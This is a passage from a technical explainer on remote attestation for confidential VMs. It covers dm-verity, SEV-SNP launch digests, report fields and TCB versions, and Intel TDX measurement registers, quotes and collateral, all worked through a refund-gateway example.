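Linux can close the gap with dm-verity, a kernel feature that checks a read-only disk against a single hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes each. A hash takes 32 bytes, so one block has room for 128 of them:

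1. The build tool hashes all 32,768 data blocks and stores the hashes in 256 further blocks.
2. It hashes those 256 blocks and stores the results in two blocks.
3. It hashes those two blocks and stores both results in one root block.
4. It hashes the root block together with a salt, an extra value mixed into each hash. The result is the root hash.

The auditor puts the root hash on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. Whenever the gateway reads a block from the disk, the kernel hashes it and checks the result against the stored hashes up to the root hash, and the read fails if anything doesn't match. An attacker who changed the program and recalculated all the stored hashes would get a different root hash, which would not match the one on the command line.

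Some of dm-verity's options weaken the check. One logs a corrupted block but still allows the read. Another checks each data block only the first time the kernel reads it, so it misses later tampering. The host controls the disk for as long as the gateway runs, so the gateway must not use either option. The auditor can confirm this if the measured command line includes the dm-verity settings along with the root hash.

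*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique on Intel TDX. The root hash goes inside a unified kernel image, which the platform measures during boot. The operating system image is also built reproducibly, so outsiders can calculate the expected measurement.

### Where to put the refund limit

Suppose the retailer and the payment service agree to lower the limit from 200 dollars to 100. If the limit is in a file on the verified disk, changing the number changes the root hash, the command line and therefore the measurement. The auditor reads the change, rebuilds the image and publishes a new reference value. The payment service adds that value to the verifier's list. The retailer then starts a new VM from the new image.

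The retailer can propose the change, but it takes effect only if the auditor and the payment service both approve it. The payment service also has to withdraw the old value, or the retailer could return to the 200-dollar image.

The retailer could instead keep the limit in a separate policy file that the gateway loads while running. The image then contains a public key and an instruction to accept only policies signed with the matching private key. Whoever holds the private key signs a file containing "limit 100, version 8", and the gateway loads it without restarting. The measurement stays the same because it covers the key and the instruction but not the limit.

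The holder of the private key now decides the limit. If the retailer alone holds it, the retailer can also sign a limit of 20,000. The payment service can prevent this by holding the key itself, or by requiring an image that accepts only policies signed by both companies.

The payment service also has to check which policy the gateway has loaded. The gateway can hash the policy together with its own public key and put the result in the report data. Yang and colleagues do something similar for pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops. They measure the fixed platform but put a hash of each pod's specification in the report data. TDX's measurement registers can only accumulate entries, so if each pod were measured there, a verifier would need the full history of pods the machine had admitted. The hash in the report data is only as reliable as the measured program that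 writes it, so the auditor has to check that part of the gateway closely.

Old policies are also a problem because version 7, with its 200-dollar limit, still has a valid signature. A running gateway can reject a rollback from version 8 to version 7. After a restart, though, it may have no record of version 8, because its verified disk is read-only and the host could restore an old copy of any other storage. The payment service therefore has to store the latest version number and check the gateway's policy version against it whenever the gateway attests.

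If the limit changes once or twice a year, measuring it into the image is simpler and leaves no policy key to steal. A signed policy makes more sense if the limit changes every week. The retailer could also combine the two, with a fixed ceiling of 200 dollars in the image and a signed policy that can set any lower limit. It could then move the limit between 100 and 200 dollars by itself, but would need the auditor and the payment service to approve anything higher.

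### Approving exact values or a signer

A list of exact reference values gives the payment service the most control, because no new image works until the service has added its measurement, but the service must update the list whenever the firmware, kernel or machine size changes. The payment service can instead approve a signer. On SEV-SNP, the signer can authorize a measurement before launch through AMD's optional Identity Block, and the attestation report then contains a hash of the signer's key. Asad and colleagues explain that the verifier can check this hash against a list of authorized signers without knowing the exact measurement. In the earlier example, the auditor would still have to calculate and sign all twelve values, but the payment service would have to track only one key.

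In exchange, the payment service has to accept whatever the signer approves. If the auditor signs, the payment service relies on the auditor to judge builds correctly and keep its private key safe. If the retailer signs, it can approve a build with a limit of 20,000 dollars, and the verifier will accept it.

A signature on an old image also remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the image. The signer can give each image a security version number and raise it when a release fixes a security problem, and the verifier can set a minimum version to accept. For example, the auditor could release the 100-dollar image as security version 8, and the payment service could reject anything lower. The service would then reject the 200-dollar image even though its signature was genuine. But the signer chooses the number, so a dishonest signer could attach a high number to a bad image.

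A transparency log makes such an approval harder to hide. It is a public record where a signer can add entries but nobody can change or remove them undetected. Wilde and colleagues recommend such a service for TEE code and suggest that the IETF's supply chain transparency working group (SCITT) could develop common standards. The log is only effective if the verifier rejects any image without proof of an entry.

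Suppose the retailer is the approved signer and prepares a special build with a 20,000-dollar limit for one weekend. It would have to log the build before the verifier accepted it, and the entry would remain after the retailer switched back. The log would not block the refunds, and someone would have to monitor it to notice the entry. That person would also need the source code and a reproducible build to find out what changed, because the limit can't be read from an entry that contains only a hash.

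### What outsiders can check when the source is closed

In the study by Wilde and colleagues, 29 of the 115 deployments had no public source code. An outsider can still check that such a program runs on genuine hardware, that its measurement is the same as last month's, and that an approved party signed it, but these checks don't show what the program does. Nor does a transparency log, which lets customers check that they all received a build from the same public list.

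The retailer could show its source privately to the auditor, who would build the image and publish only the reference value. The payment service would then rely on the auditor's word that the limit is 200 dollars. With Kettle, the auditor does not have to repeat the build. The retailer can send its source over an encrypted connection into the attested build VM, where the host cannot read it. The resulting record identifies the exact source version, so an auditor who has read that version can confirm that the binary came from it.

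Sometimes only the rules need to stay secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes measuring a funding agency's confidential scoring rubric. An outside auditor can then confirm which version the agency used, but applicants cannot read the rubric and tailor their proposals to it. The retailer might also want to keep its refund limit secret, since customers who knew it could keep their claims just below it.

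However, a reproducible image would reveal the limit. If everything except the limit is public, a customer can rebuild the image with every whole-dollar limit from 1 to 1,000 and see which one produces the published measurement. To keep the limit secret, the retailer would have to add a long random value to the policy file and share that value only with the auditor and the payment service.

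## Measuring and attesting on AMD SEV-SNP

After the auditor publishes a reference value, the retailer asks the cloud provider to start the gateway on a rented AMD server. The provider's hypervisor has to load the image, but SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as an attacker. The AMD Secure Processor therefore keeps a running record of every memory page the hypervisor supplies, and the VM cannot start until that record is complete. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the commands the hypervisor must use.

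### The launch, step by step

1. The hypervisor gives up one page of memory. The secure processor uses it for the guest context, which holds the VM's encryption keys, its launch settings and its unfinished measurement. The secure processor encrypts this page, and the hypervisor cannot write to it.
2. The hypervisor passes on the launch settings, which AMD calls the guest policy. The secure processor fixes them for the life of the VM and begins the launch digest, the hash that will become the measurement.
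3. The hypervisor states which identifier it will run the VM under. The secure processor installs the VM's memory key for that identifier.
4. The hypervisor submits the image page by page. The secure processor encrypts each page with the VM's key and adds it to the launch digest.
5. The hypervisor ends the launch. The secure processor fixes the digest and copies it into every later attestation report.

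The hypervisor can run the VM only after the fifth step, and from then on the secure processor rejects any command to add launch pages.

Asad and colleagues describe how the digest grows. For each page, the secure processor hashes the contents with SHA-384. It puts this hash in a small record along with the digest so far, the page's address inside the VM, the type of page and the access that each privilege level has to it. The hash of that record is the new digest:

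new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(contents), address, type, permissions)

A two-page example shows why the pages' order and addresses matter. Suppose page A contains program code and page B contains settings. To keep the numbers small, we replace SHA-384 with a toy rule that multiplies the old digest by 7, adds 3 times the page's contents, adds the page's address, and keeps the last two digits. The digest starts at 0, the contents of A are 12, and the contents of B are 5.

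| Launch | Digest after one page | Final digest |
|---|---|---|
| A at address 1, then B at address 2 | 37 | 76 |
| B at address 2, then A at address 1 | 17 | 56 |
| A at address 2, then B at address 1 | 38 | 82 |

In the last launch, both pages have approved contents, but their addresses are swapped. A processor that starts at address 1 would try to run the settings as code. The digest has to include each page's address because otherwise a hypervisor could rearrange approved pages into an unapproved program.

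Both launches leave memory in the same state, so the change of order is harmless here. The final digests still differ because each step starts from the previous step's result. The auditor's tool therefore has to process the pages in the same order as the hypervisor. The toy rule, unlike SHA-384, would let anyone find other contents that also produce a final digest of 76.

### What the launch digest leaves out

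The digest covers the addresses of some pages but not their contents. One is the secrets page, where the secure processor puts random keys that the VM will use to communicate with it. If the digest covered those keys, the gateway's measurement would change at every launch and the auditor could not predict it.

Another is the CPUID page, a table of processor features that the hypervisor fills in. Asad and colleagues describe its contents as measured in one passage and unmeasured in another. The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* supports the second version. The digest does not cover the values, but the secure processor checks them against its own rules when the hypervisor submits the page. The documentation adds that the table protects a VM only if the kernel uses it at every stage of boot. The auditor must therefore check that the gateway's kernel does so, because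 the measurement cannot show whether the hypervisor supplied false values during startup.

The digest also excludes files the VM mounts later, changes to its memory and code it downloads. The root hash on the command line covers the gateway's read-only disk, but downloading a plug-in would not change the gateway's measurement.

### Privilege levels and the Secure VM Service Module

Normally the operating system kernel controls everything inside a VM, so an attacker who took over the gateway's kernel could read the payment credential and request evidence in the gateway's name. To limit this damage, SEV-SNP provides four VM privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. They are separate from the usual division between the kernel and applications.

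For every 4-kilobyte page of memory, the hardware stores read, write and execute permissions for each level. When the VM accepts a new page, level 0 has full access and the others have none. Software can grant access only to less privileged levels, and it cannot grant more access than it has.

Level 0 often belongs to a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), a small program that the hypervisor loads as part of the image. The launch digest covers the module, so a different version gives a different measurement. The ordinary kernel runs at a less privileged level and cannot read or change the module's memory. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) standardizes how a kernel communicates with such a module but leaves the module's internals to whoever writes it. The auditor therefore has to read the code of the particular module in the image.

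The kernel needs the module for operations that only level 0 can perform, such as accepting new memory pages or adding a virtual processor. The hypervisor controls when each level runs, so it could return control to the kernel without running the module. Asad and colleagues explain that the kernel guards against this by setting a flag with each request, which the module clears when the work is done. If the flag is still set when the kernel resumes, the kernel repeats the request.

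The secrets page contains four communication keys, one for each privilege level. After the module starts, it erases the level 0 key from the page, so the kernel cannot send messages as level 0. AMD's rules let software request a report only for its own level or a less privileged one, so the module must have requested any report marked level 0.

A VM can also run its kernel at level 0 without a module. That leaves less code to audit but removes the separation. In the refund gateway, the module would protect only what the retailer put inside it. An attacker who took over the kernel could still change the 200-dollar rule if the rule ran as an ordinary program under that kernel.

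### Adding run-time measurements with a virtual TPM

A service module can host a virtual TPM, which extends measurement beyond the launch. Software can change a TPM's measurement register only by submitting a new measurement. The TPM then replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement. The register therefore works like the launch digest, except that software can keep adding measurements while the VM runs.

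Suppose the gateway loads a currency-conversion library. Before the library runs, the kernel hashes the file, writes the hash in a log and sends it to the virtual TPM, which adds it to a hash chain whose latest value is kept in a register. Later the virtual TPM signs that value. The verifier recalculates the chain from the log, and if the result matches the signed value, nobody has altered or removed an entry. The verifier can then compare each logged hash with a list of approved files.

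The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a virtual TPM in this VM, since the provider could run another virtual TPM elsewhere. The module can obtain a hardware-signed report tied to a manifest, which lists the services the module offers and can include the virtual TPM's public key. AMD added a new format for the virtual TPM's part of the manifest in March 2026.

These measurements include only what the kernel reports. An attacker who controls the kernel can load a program without reporting it, but cannot erase reports made before the attack, because that would require reversing the hash chain. An attacker who changes the refund limit in memory without loading a file leaves no entry.

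### What the attestation report contains

The gateway can ask the secure processor for a report whenever it needs one. It sends the request through the hypervisor, encrypted with one of the keys from the secrets page and numbered in sequence. The hypervisor can block the request, but the encryption and numbering should prevent the hypervisor from reading, changing or replaying it.

Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP*, tested this design with a mathematical model of the interface and found that messages between a VM and the secure processor are not tied to one machine. They show several attacks that exploit this, including one that compromises the integrity of attestation reports. According to AMD, the communication keys move with a VM when it migrates to another server. The refund gateway does not need to move while it runs, so the retailer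 can forbid migration in the launch settings. This is a sensible precaution, but it may not stop every attack in the paper.

The report itself has 672 bytes of data, followed by a signature. These fields matter most for policy enforcement:

| Field | Size in bytes | Contents | Use in the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 48 | The final launch digest | Identifies the approved gateway image |
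| Guest policy | 8 | The launch settings | Shows whether the host can debug the VM |
| Platform information | 8 | The machine's security settings | Shows which hardware protections are on |
| Report data | 64 | Whatever the VM supplies | Carries the hash of the gateway's public key |
| Privilege level | 4 | The level named in the request | Separates the service module from the kernel |
| Chip identity | 64 | A number unique to the processor | Identifies the server |
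| Report identity | 32 | A number that lasts as long as the VM | Shows whether the gateway has restarted |

The launch digest does not include the guest policy, so the hypervisor could start the approved image with debugging allowed and the measurement would still match. Debugging lets the host decrypt the VM's memory and write new data into it. The provider could copy the payment credential or change 200 to 20,000. The debug bit in the policy field shows whether debugging is allowed, and the host cannot switch debugging on later because the policy is fixed at launch.

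Two other policy bits protect against leaks. One of them controls whether the VM requires ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from seeing the VM's ciphertext. SEV-SNP encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time, so a hypervisor that watches the ciphertext can tell when a value in memory returns to an earlier state. Researchers have used such patterns in practical attacks. If the bit is 1, the VM requires ciphertext hiding. If it is 0, the VM will run with or without it.

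The other bit blocks the hypervisor from using the commands that move a VM's pages in memory. Asad and colleagues report that AMD added it after attackers used such moves to learn more from the ciphertext. The bit is newer than the January 2025 specification, which reserves that part of the policy field and requires it to be zero, so a retailer that wants this protection needs newer firmware.

The platform information describes the machine instead of the VM's requirements. It shows whether ciphertext hiding is on, whether two threads can share a processor core, and whether the host can read the processor's power use, since those readings can leak information about a computation. It also shows whether the machine has checked for memory aliases since its last reset. An alias is a second address that refers to the same physical memory, and an attacker can use one to get around the hardware's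 access checks.

A verifier needs to check the report data and the privilege level together, because since October 2024 AMD's interface has also let the host request a report about a VM. Such a report has the gateway's correct measurement and a genuine signature, but its report data is all zeros and its privilege level is a special value outside the range 0 to 3. It shows that the gateway is running on that server, but not that the payment service is connected to the gateway, because it contains no hash of the gateway's key.

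A separate 32-byte field, host data, contains whatever the hypervisor supplied at launch, which might be the provider's customer number. The secure processor signs this field with the rest of the report, but the signature proves only that the host supplied the value, so the payment service should not treat it as coming from the gateway.

### Four versions of the trusted firmware

The report also includes TCB values, which show how recent the platform's firmware is. Each value combines the security version numbers of four components: the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode that runs on the main processor cores. AMD's "Turin" processors add a fifth component and arrange the numbers differently, so a verifier must know the processor family to read them.

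There are four such values because the provider can update firmware while VMs are running:

- The current TCB is the version running now.
- The committed TCB is the oldest version to which the host can return.
- The reported TCB is the version from which the secure processor derives the key that signs the report.
- The launch TCB is the version that was running when this VM started or arrived from another machine.

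Suppose the gateway starts on firmware with security version 8, and AMD then releases version 9 to fix a flaw. The table shows each TCB value as a single number to keep the example short.

| Event | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway starts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The provider installs version 9 on trial | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The provider commits to version 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
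| The provider sets the reported version back to 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| The provider removes that setting | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The retailer restarts the gateway | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

During the trial, the provider can still go back to version 8. After it commits, the secure processor rejects the older firmware.

In the fourth row, the server runs the fixed firmware but signs with the key for the flawed version. The provider might choose this because each new version brings a new signing key, and customers need time to fetch the matching certificates. In the meantime, a verifier that requires a reported version of at least 9 would reject the gateway, and refunds would stop even though the server was up to date.

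The payment service should set its minimum for the reported version, as Asad and colleagues recommend, because the signature supports that version but not the current version. Suppose the flaw in version 8 lets an attacker steal that version's signing key. The attacker could then use the stolen key to sign a false report that gives the current version as 9. The attacker could not sign with the key for version 9, because firmware can derive signing keys for its own version and older ones but not for newer ones.

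The launch version stays at 8 until the retailer restarts the gateway. This matters if the flaw could have affected the launch, because installing version 9 afterwards does not repeat the launch.

### Mitigation vectors

Some fixes need more than new firmware, because the platform also has to apply them and confirm that they are in place. Version 3 of the attestation report, which AMD defined in the January 2025 specification, does not show whether the platform has done so. Version 5 adds two mitigation vectors, one for launch and one for the time of the report. In each vector, one bit represents the fix for one vulnerability.

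The Linux kernel (2026) gives the host a similar pair of lists, one for fixes the firmware supports and one for fixes it has verified. The host can send the firmware a request to verify a fix that is missing from the second list. The meaning of each bit depends on the processor and the bug, so the verifier needs the AMD security bulletins that define it.

Suppose version 9 supports a fix that AMD has assigned to the third bit, and the provider installs the firmware but forgets to have the fix verified. The reported TCB is 9, so a check of the version alone would accept the server. The third bit of the current vector is still 0, which reveals the omission. Once the provider corrects it, that bit becomes 1 in the current vector but stays 0 in the launch vector because the gateway started without the fix.

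### From AMD's root key to the key in the chip

The signature on a report is useful only if the payment service can connect it to AMD. Three kinds of key make up the chain:

1. The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs its own certificate. AMD keeps it in dedicated security hardware and uses it only to certify the next key.
2. The AMD SEV Key (ASK) belongs to one family of processors and signs the certificates for individual chips.
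3. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) signs the attestation reports.

The secure processor derives the VCEK from secrets built into the chip and from the reported TCB, so each combination of chip and firmware version has a different key. AMD runs a service that supplies the matching certificates. By design, no software can read the chip's secrets, but researchers have extracted them from an early generation of SEV-SNP processors.

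*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) points out that the secure processor signs each report locally. The server therefore does not have to contact AMD when the gateway requests a report. A verifier that already has the certificates can check the signature offline, but it still needs a recent list of revoked certificates, and a firmware update will require a new VCEK certificate.

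A VCEK certificate identifies one physical processor, and some cloud providers do not want customers to be able to tell their servers apart, so AMD offers them the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD's key service holds secret seeds for each enrolled provider. When the provider requests a key for a server, the service derives it from the provider's seed and the firmware version, then encrypts it so that only that server's secure processor can load it. A VM can choose between the two keys unless the host requires it to use the VLEK.

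Asad and colleagues consider the VLEK equivalent to the VCEK except that it does not identify the chip. But the keys also differ in how many servers a leak would affect. According to AMD, a VLEK depends on the provider's seed and the firmware version, and the chip affects only how the key is encrypted for delivery, so servers with the same seed and version would share a signing key. Someone who extracted it from one server could forge reports for all of them, whereas a stolen VCEK works only for the chip it came from. AMD could revoke a stolen VCEK without affecting other servers, but revoking a VLEK could stop every gateway that relied on it.

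To accept refunds only from particular servers, the payment service needs reports signed with a VCEK. The provider can also have the firmware fill the chip identity field with zeros or leave the report unsigned. An unsigned report has only zeros in its signature field and proves nothing.

### Stopping an unapproved image before it starts

By default, the secure processor measures any image and lets it run. If the provider loaded the wrong build of the gateway, the payment service would find out only when it received the attestation report. The Identity Block, which lets a verifier approve a signer instead of a list of measurements, can also prevent the wrong build from launching.

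Before launch, the auditor signs a block that contains the expected launch digest and guest policy, identifiers for the image, and the image's security version number. The hypervisor passes the block to the secure processor when it ends the launch. The secure processor checks the signature and compares the expected digest and policy with the actual ones. If the signature is invalid or either value doesn't match, the launch fails and the VM never runs. If all the checks pass, later attestation reports include a hash of the auditor's public key.

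The protection works against mistakes, such as an old image left in the provider's storage. It is weaker against a dishonest provider, because the hypervisor supplies the block. Such a provider could leave the block out, or sign a new one for its own image with its own key, and the secure processor would still allow the launch. The payment service can detect this because the report would lack the hash of the auditor's key.

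The block also affects which keys a VM can obtain, whether or not anyone reads a report. A VM can request a key from the secure processor to encrypt its stored data, and the secure processor always mixes the identity of the block's signer into that key. If the gateway encrypts its running total of refunds for each customer with such a key, an image that the provider started without the auditor's block would receive a different key and could not decrypt the totals. The gateway can also have its security version mixed into the key, and the secure processor rejects any version higher than the one in the block. An image that the auditor signed as version 7 therefore cannot obtain the key that protects the data of version 8.

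## Measuring and attesting on Intel TDX

If the cloud provider has Intel servers instead of AMD ones, the retailer can run the same gateway in a trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential VM. The payment service must still check which program started and on what firmware. TDX records this information in five measurement registers instead of one, and one component takes the measurements while another signs the evidence.

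### The trust domain and the TDX module

On Intel TDX, software called the TDX module handles each launch, whereas SEV-SNP uses a separate processor on the chip. The module runs on the main processor cores in a special mode and in memory that the hypervisor cannot read. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a trust domain, give the domain memory or start it, and the module rejects any request that doesn't fit the domain's current state.

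One loader verifies and loads a second, which verifies and loads the module. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google engineers, describes a further component, MCHECK, which checks that the platform is set up correctly. MCHECK is closed source and undocumented, so the payment service has to trust it without an independent audit.

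A launch takes four steps:

1. The hypervisor asks the module to create a domain. The module programs an encryption key for the domain's memory into the hardware.
2. The hypervisor supplies the domain's settings, known as attributes, which include whether the host may debug the domain.
3. The hypervisor adds virtual processors and memory pages, and has the module extend the measurement with the pages' contents.
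4. The hypervisor ends the build. The measurement is now final, and the domain can run.

The result is MRTD, a 48-byte SHA-384 hash that stays the same for the life of the domain. It usually covers less than AMD's launch digest does when the host passes the kernel directly. Yang and colleagues describe MRTD as covering only the virtual firmware, which then measures the kernel into a different register. A verifier that checked only MRTD would therefore accept the approved firmware with any kernel.

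### Four registers that software extends

The other four registers are the run-time measurement registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3]. They start at zero, and software in the domain extends them in the same way as a virtual TPM's register:

new = SHA-384(old || data)

The sign || means the processor joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The data is usually itself the hash of a file or setting.

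A toy hash with two-digit values shows how this works. It joins the old value and the data into one four-digit number, multiplies by 7, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the gateway extends RTMR[3] first with the hash of its settings, 41, and then with the hash of refund policy version 8, which is 58:

- The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 41 gives 0041, and 41 × 7 = 287, which leaves a remainder of 93.
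- Joining 93 and 58 gives 9358, and 9358 × 7 = 65,506, which leaves a remainder of 31.

The evidence contains only the final value, 31, so the gateway also sends its event log, which lists both entries in order. The verifier replays this log the same way it would replay a virtual TPM's log. The table shows the result for the true log and for three false ones.

| Log that the verifier receives | After the first entry | Final value | Matches 31? |
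|---|---|---|---|
| Settings (41), policy version 8 (58) | 93 | 31 | Yes |
| Policy version 8 (58), settings (41) | 18 | 83 | No |
| Settings (41), policy version 7 (24) | 93 | 84 | No |
| Settings (41) only | 93 | 93 | No |

The log needs no signature of its own because any change to its hashes gives a different final value. The labels don't affect that value, so the replay would still succeed if someone wrote "policy version 8" beside the hash of a different policy. The verifier therefore has to ignore the label and look up each hash in its own list of approved files.

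### What goes into each register

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) maps the registers to those of an ordinary TPM. The table combines this mapping with the conventions in Intel (2023), the specification of Intel's attestation libraries.

| Register | What extends it | Usual contents | In the refund gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | The TDX module | Virtual firmware | The approved firmware build |
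| RTMR[0] | The virtual firmware | Firmware data and configuration | The settings of the virtual machine |
| RTMR[1] | The virtual firmware | Kernel, initial ramdisk and boot parameters | The kernel and the root hash of the disk |
| RTMR[2] | The operating system | Programs and other files outside the kernel | Libraries that the kernel measures before use |
| RTMR[3] | The application or its platform | Whatever the workload's owner chooses | The gateway's settings and refund policy |

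These are only conventions. Intel warns that the contents and the log can differ between firmware vendors and advises users to ask the vendor. The auditor has to ask the vendor of the provider's firmware before calculating reference values, because one vendor might record a kernel setting in RTMR[1] and another might record it in RTMR[2].

If the refund limit is part of the image, RTMR[1] covers it through the disk's root hash. If the limit is in a separate signed policy, the gateway can extend RTMR[3] with the policy's hash before applying the policy. Each later policy adds another entry to the log. If the retailer raised the limit to 20,000 dollars for a weekend and then returned it to 200, the log would have to include both changes to match the register. A hash in the report data would show only the policy in force at the time of the request.

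The register loses this history when the domain restarts. Its log also grows with every change, but a refund policy that changes weekly adds only 52 entries a year. The gateway can therefore use both methods, recording the history in RTMR[3] and putting the current policy's hash in the report data.

Yang and colleagues use RTMR[3] for the parts of their platform that should not change. The program that manages each machine extends the register with its configuration and its public key. After setup, the program sets a flag that stops further extensions, and it rejects any new pod that requests special privileges. The freeze depends on this program because the flag is in software. If an attacker managed to extend the register anyway, its value would change and the verifier would detect it.

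The evidence also has fields that the domain's creator fills in, such as an owner's identity and a configuration number. On a rented server, the creator is the provider's hypervisor, so these fields deserve no more trust than AMD's host data field.

### From a local report to a signed quote

The TDX module produces a local report, which only software on the same machine can check. On ordinary deployments, the module cannot yet sign evidence for remote verifiers, so a quoting enclave checks the report and signs it to produce a quote. The quoting enclave is a small program protected by SGX, Intel's process-level TEE. It runs outside the trust domain because SGX enclaves cannot run inside one.

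The gateway obtains a quote as follows:

1. It passes 64 bytes of report data, such as a hash of its public key, to the TDX module.
2. The module collects MRTD, the four run-time registers and the domain's attributes. The processor adds the measurement of the module itself and computes a message authentication code over the whole report. This code is a checksum that depends on a secret key, which the hypervisor does not have.
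3. The gateway sends the report to the quoting enclave by way of the hypervisor.
4. The quoting enclave has the processor check the code. If it is correct, a TDX module on this machine produced the report, and nobody has altered it since.
5. The quoting enclave signs the report's contents with its attestation key and returns the quote.

On Linux servers, the request in the third step passes from the kernel's virtualization software to QEMU, and then to a quote generation service that the provider runs. According to *docs/system/i386*, a proposed addition to QEMU's documentation, the operator must configure the address of this service. If the provider omits the address or blocks the request, the gateway gets no quote and refunds stop. The provider cannot change the report without invalidating the code, but it can read the report data, so the gateway should never put a secret there.

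### Whose key signs the quote

According to Intel's specification, the quoting enclave on each server generates its own attestation key pair, and the private key never leaves the enclave. Some secondary accounts of TDX contradict this by describing one global attestation key for all Intel machines.

A second SGX program, the provisioning certification enclave, certifies the new key. The quoting enclave sends the certification enclave the public key and a local SGX report that contains the key's hash. The certification enclave checks that the report came from the same machine, derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the processor, and signs the report with it. Intel issues the PCK's certificate, which chains up to Intel's root certificate. The verifier can then follow the chain from the root to the PCK certificate, the attestation key, and finally the quote.

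The PCK depends on the individual processor package or platform, the hardware's firmware level, and the signer and version of the certification enclave. It therefore resembles AMD's VCEK more than the VLEK, which several servers can share. Rezabek and colleagues note that the quote also contains an identifier unique to the processor, so the payment service could accept refunds only from certain servers.

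Intel can revoke one stolen key without affecting other servers, as AMD can with a VCEK. Until Intel does, a thief could sign a false quote containing the gateway's measurement, and a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel platform would accept it. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted such keys.

To get a certificate, the provider sends Intel's certification service the platform's identifier and the version numbers of its components. Servers with several processor sockets must register first. If the provider uses a certificate for an older firmware level than the one the server is running, the quote proves only that the server is at least at that older level. The payment service may then reject a fully patched server because the provider has not fetched the newer certificate.

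### Collateral and what it covers

A quote is not enough for the verifier to decide whether the platform is sound. It also needs signed data from Intel, called collateral:

- TCB information lists the versions of the platform's components and the security status that Intel gives to each combination.
- The quoting enclave identity gives the measurements and version to expect from a genuine quoting enclave.
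- Revocation lists name certificates that Intel has withdrawn.
- The certificate chains connect all of these to Intel's root.

The verifier checks the quoting enclave's identity because a platform's owner can install a quoting enclave from another signer. Intel does not vouch for quotes from such an enclave, and without this check a dishonest provider could use its own enclave to sign false quotes.

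Intel's verification library uses the collateral to check the certificates, the quoting enclave, the signature on the quote and the platform's versions. It does not check which program is in the domain. If the retailer launched a gateway with a limit of 20,000 dollars on a fully patched server, the library would still return the best possible result. The verifier itself has to compare MRTD and the run-time registers with the auditor's reference values.

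The verifier also has to check that all the debug flags in the attributes are zero, since setting any one of them gives the host access to the domain. Intel also mentions the SEPT_VE_DISABLE attribute, which should be set for Linux so that the host can't trigger an exception in the kernel by removing a page of memory the kernel is using.

### TCB status values

The verifier gives a platform the status of the highest level in Intel's list that the platform meets in every component. Suppose the first level has the status UpToDate and requires at least version 9 of the TDX module and version 5 of the microcode. The second has the status OutOfDate and requires at least module version 8 and microcode version 5. A server with module version 8 and microcode version 6 doesn't meet the first level because its module is too old. It meets the second, so its status is OutOfDate even though its microcode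 is newer than required.

The first four definitions in this table come from the documentation of Intel's own verification service.

| Status | Meaning | A reasonable response from the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest patches, and no known security advisory applies | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the latest patches, but software in the domain must guard against a known flaw | Accept if the auditor confirms that the image does so |
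| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the latest patches, but a hardware setting leaves it exposed | Ask the provider to change the setting |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the previous two problems apply | Require both remedies |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks security patches | Reject, or allow a short grace period |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks patches and also needs a different setting | Reject until the provider has fixed both |
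| Revoked | Intel has withdrawn its trust in the platform's keys or version | Reject |

An auditor can resolve SWHardeningNeeded from the measured image, because the auditor can read its code and the registers show that this code started. The image doesn't include hardware settings. For example, Intel's guidance for SGX lists an advisory for which a platform gets the configuration status if hyper-threading (two threads sharing a core) is on. For servers with several processor sockets, the verification library can report whether hyper-threading is on, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the provider's claim.

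Accepting only UpToDate would stop refunds whenever the provider was late with a patch. Intel's library therefore also returns the date of the platform's level. The payment service could accept an OutOfDate server for 30 days, or accept it only if the level's date is no earlier than the publication date of a particular security advisory. The second rule means the server has the patches for that advisory and all earlier ones.

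The library can also list the advisories that still apply, but a verifier should be careful about relying on that list. Intel acknowledged that it could be incomplete, showing five advisories instead of seven, and added the missing entries to its data for two processor generations as a workaround. A payment service that accepted an outdated server because every listed advisory seemed harmless could have overlooked serious problems described in the two missing advisories.

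### Caching the collateral

The verifier can check a quote without contacting Intel each time, because providers commonly keep PCK certificates and other collateral on a local caching server, and the verifier can also keep its own copy. Intel's signatures let the verifier detect any changes to the data, but a cache can still return an old version.

Suppose the provider's cache stores TCB information on 1 March, when module version 8 is UpToDate. On 10 March Intel publishes new information that makes version 8 OutOfDate. The cached copy still has a valid signature and has not expired, so a verifier that reads from the provider's cache would still accept the server.

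Each edition of the TCB information has an evaluation number, and the payment service can reject editions below a minimum number. This check works even if the verifier lacks the reliable clock it would need to tell whether a file has expired. For verifiers running on machines their owners do not fully trust, Intel offers an SGX enclave that performs the verification and protects the result from alteration by the rest of the machine.

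### TDX and SEV-SNP compared

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time registers | Four, in every quote | None in the hardware report, though a virtual TPM can add them |
| Who signs | A quoting enclave, with a key that it generated on the server | The AMD Secure Processor, with a key derived from the chip or the provider's seed |
| How to judge firmware | Intel's signed list turns version numbers into a status | The verifier compares version numbers with its own minimum |

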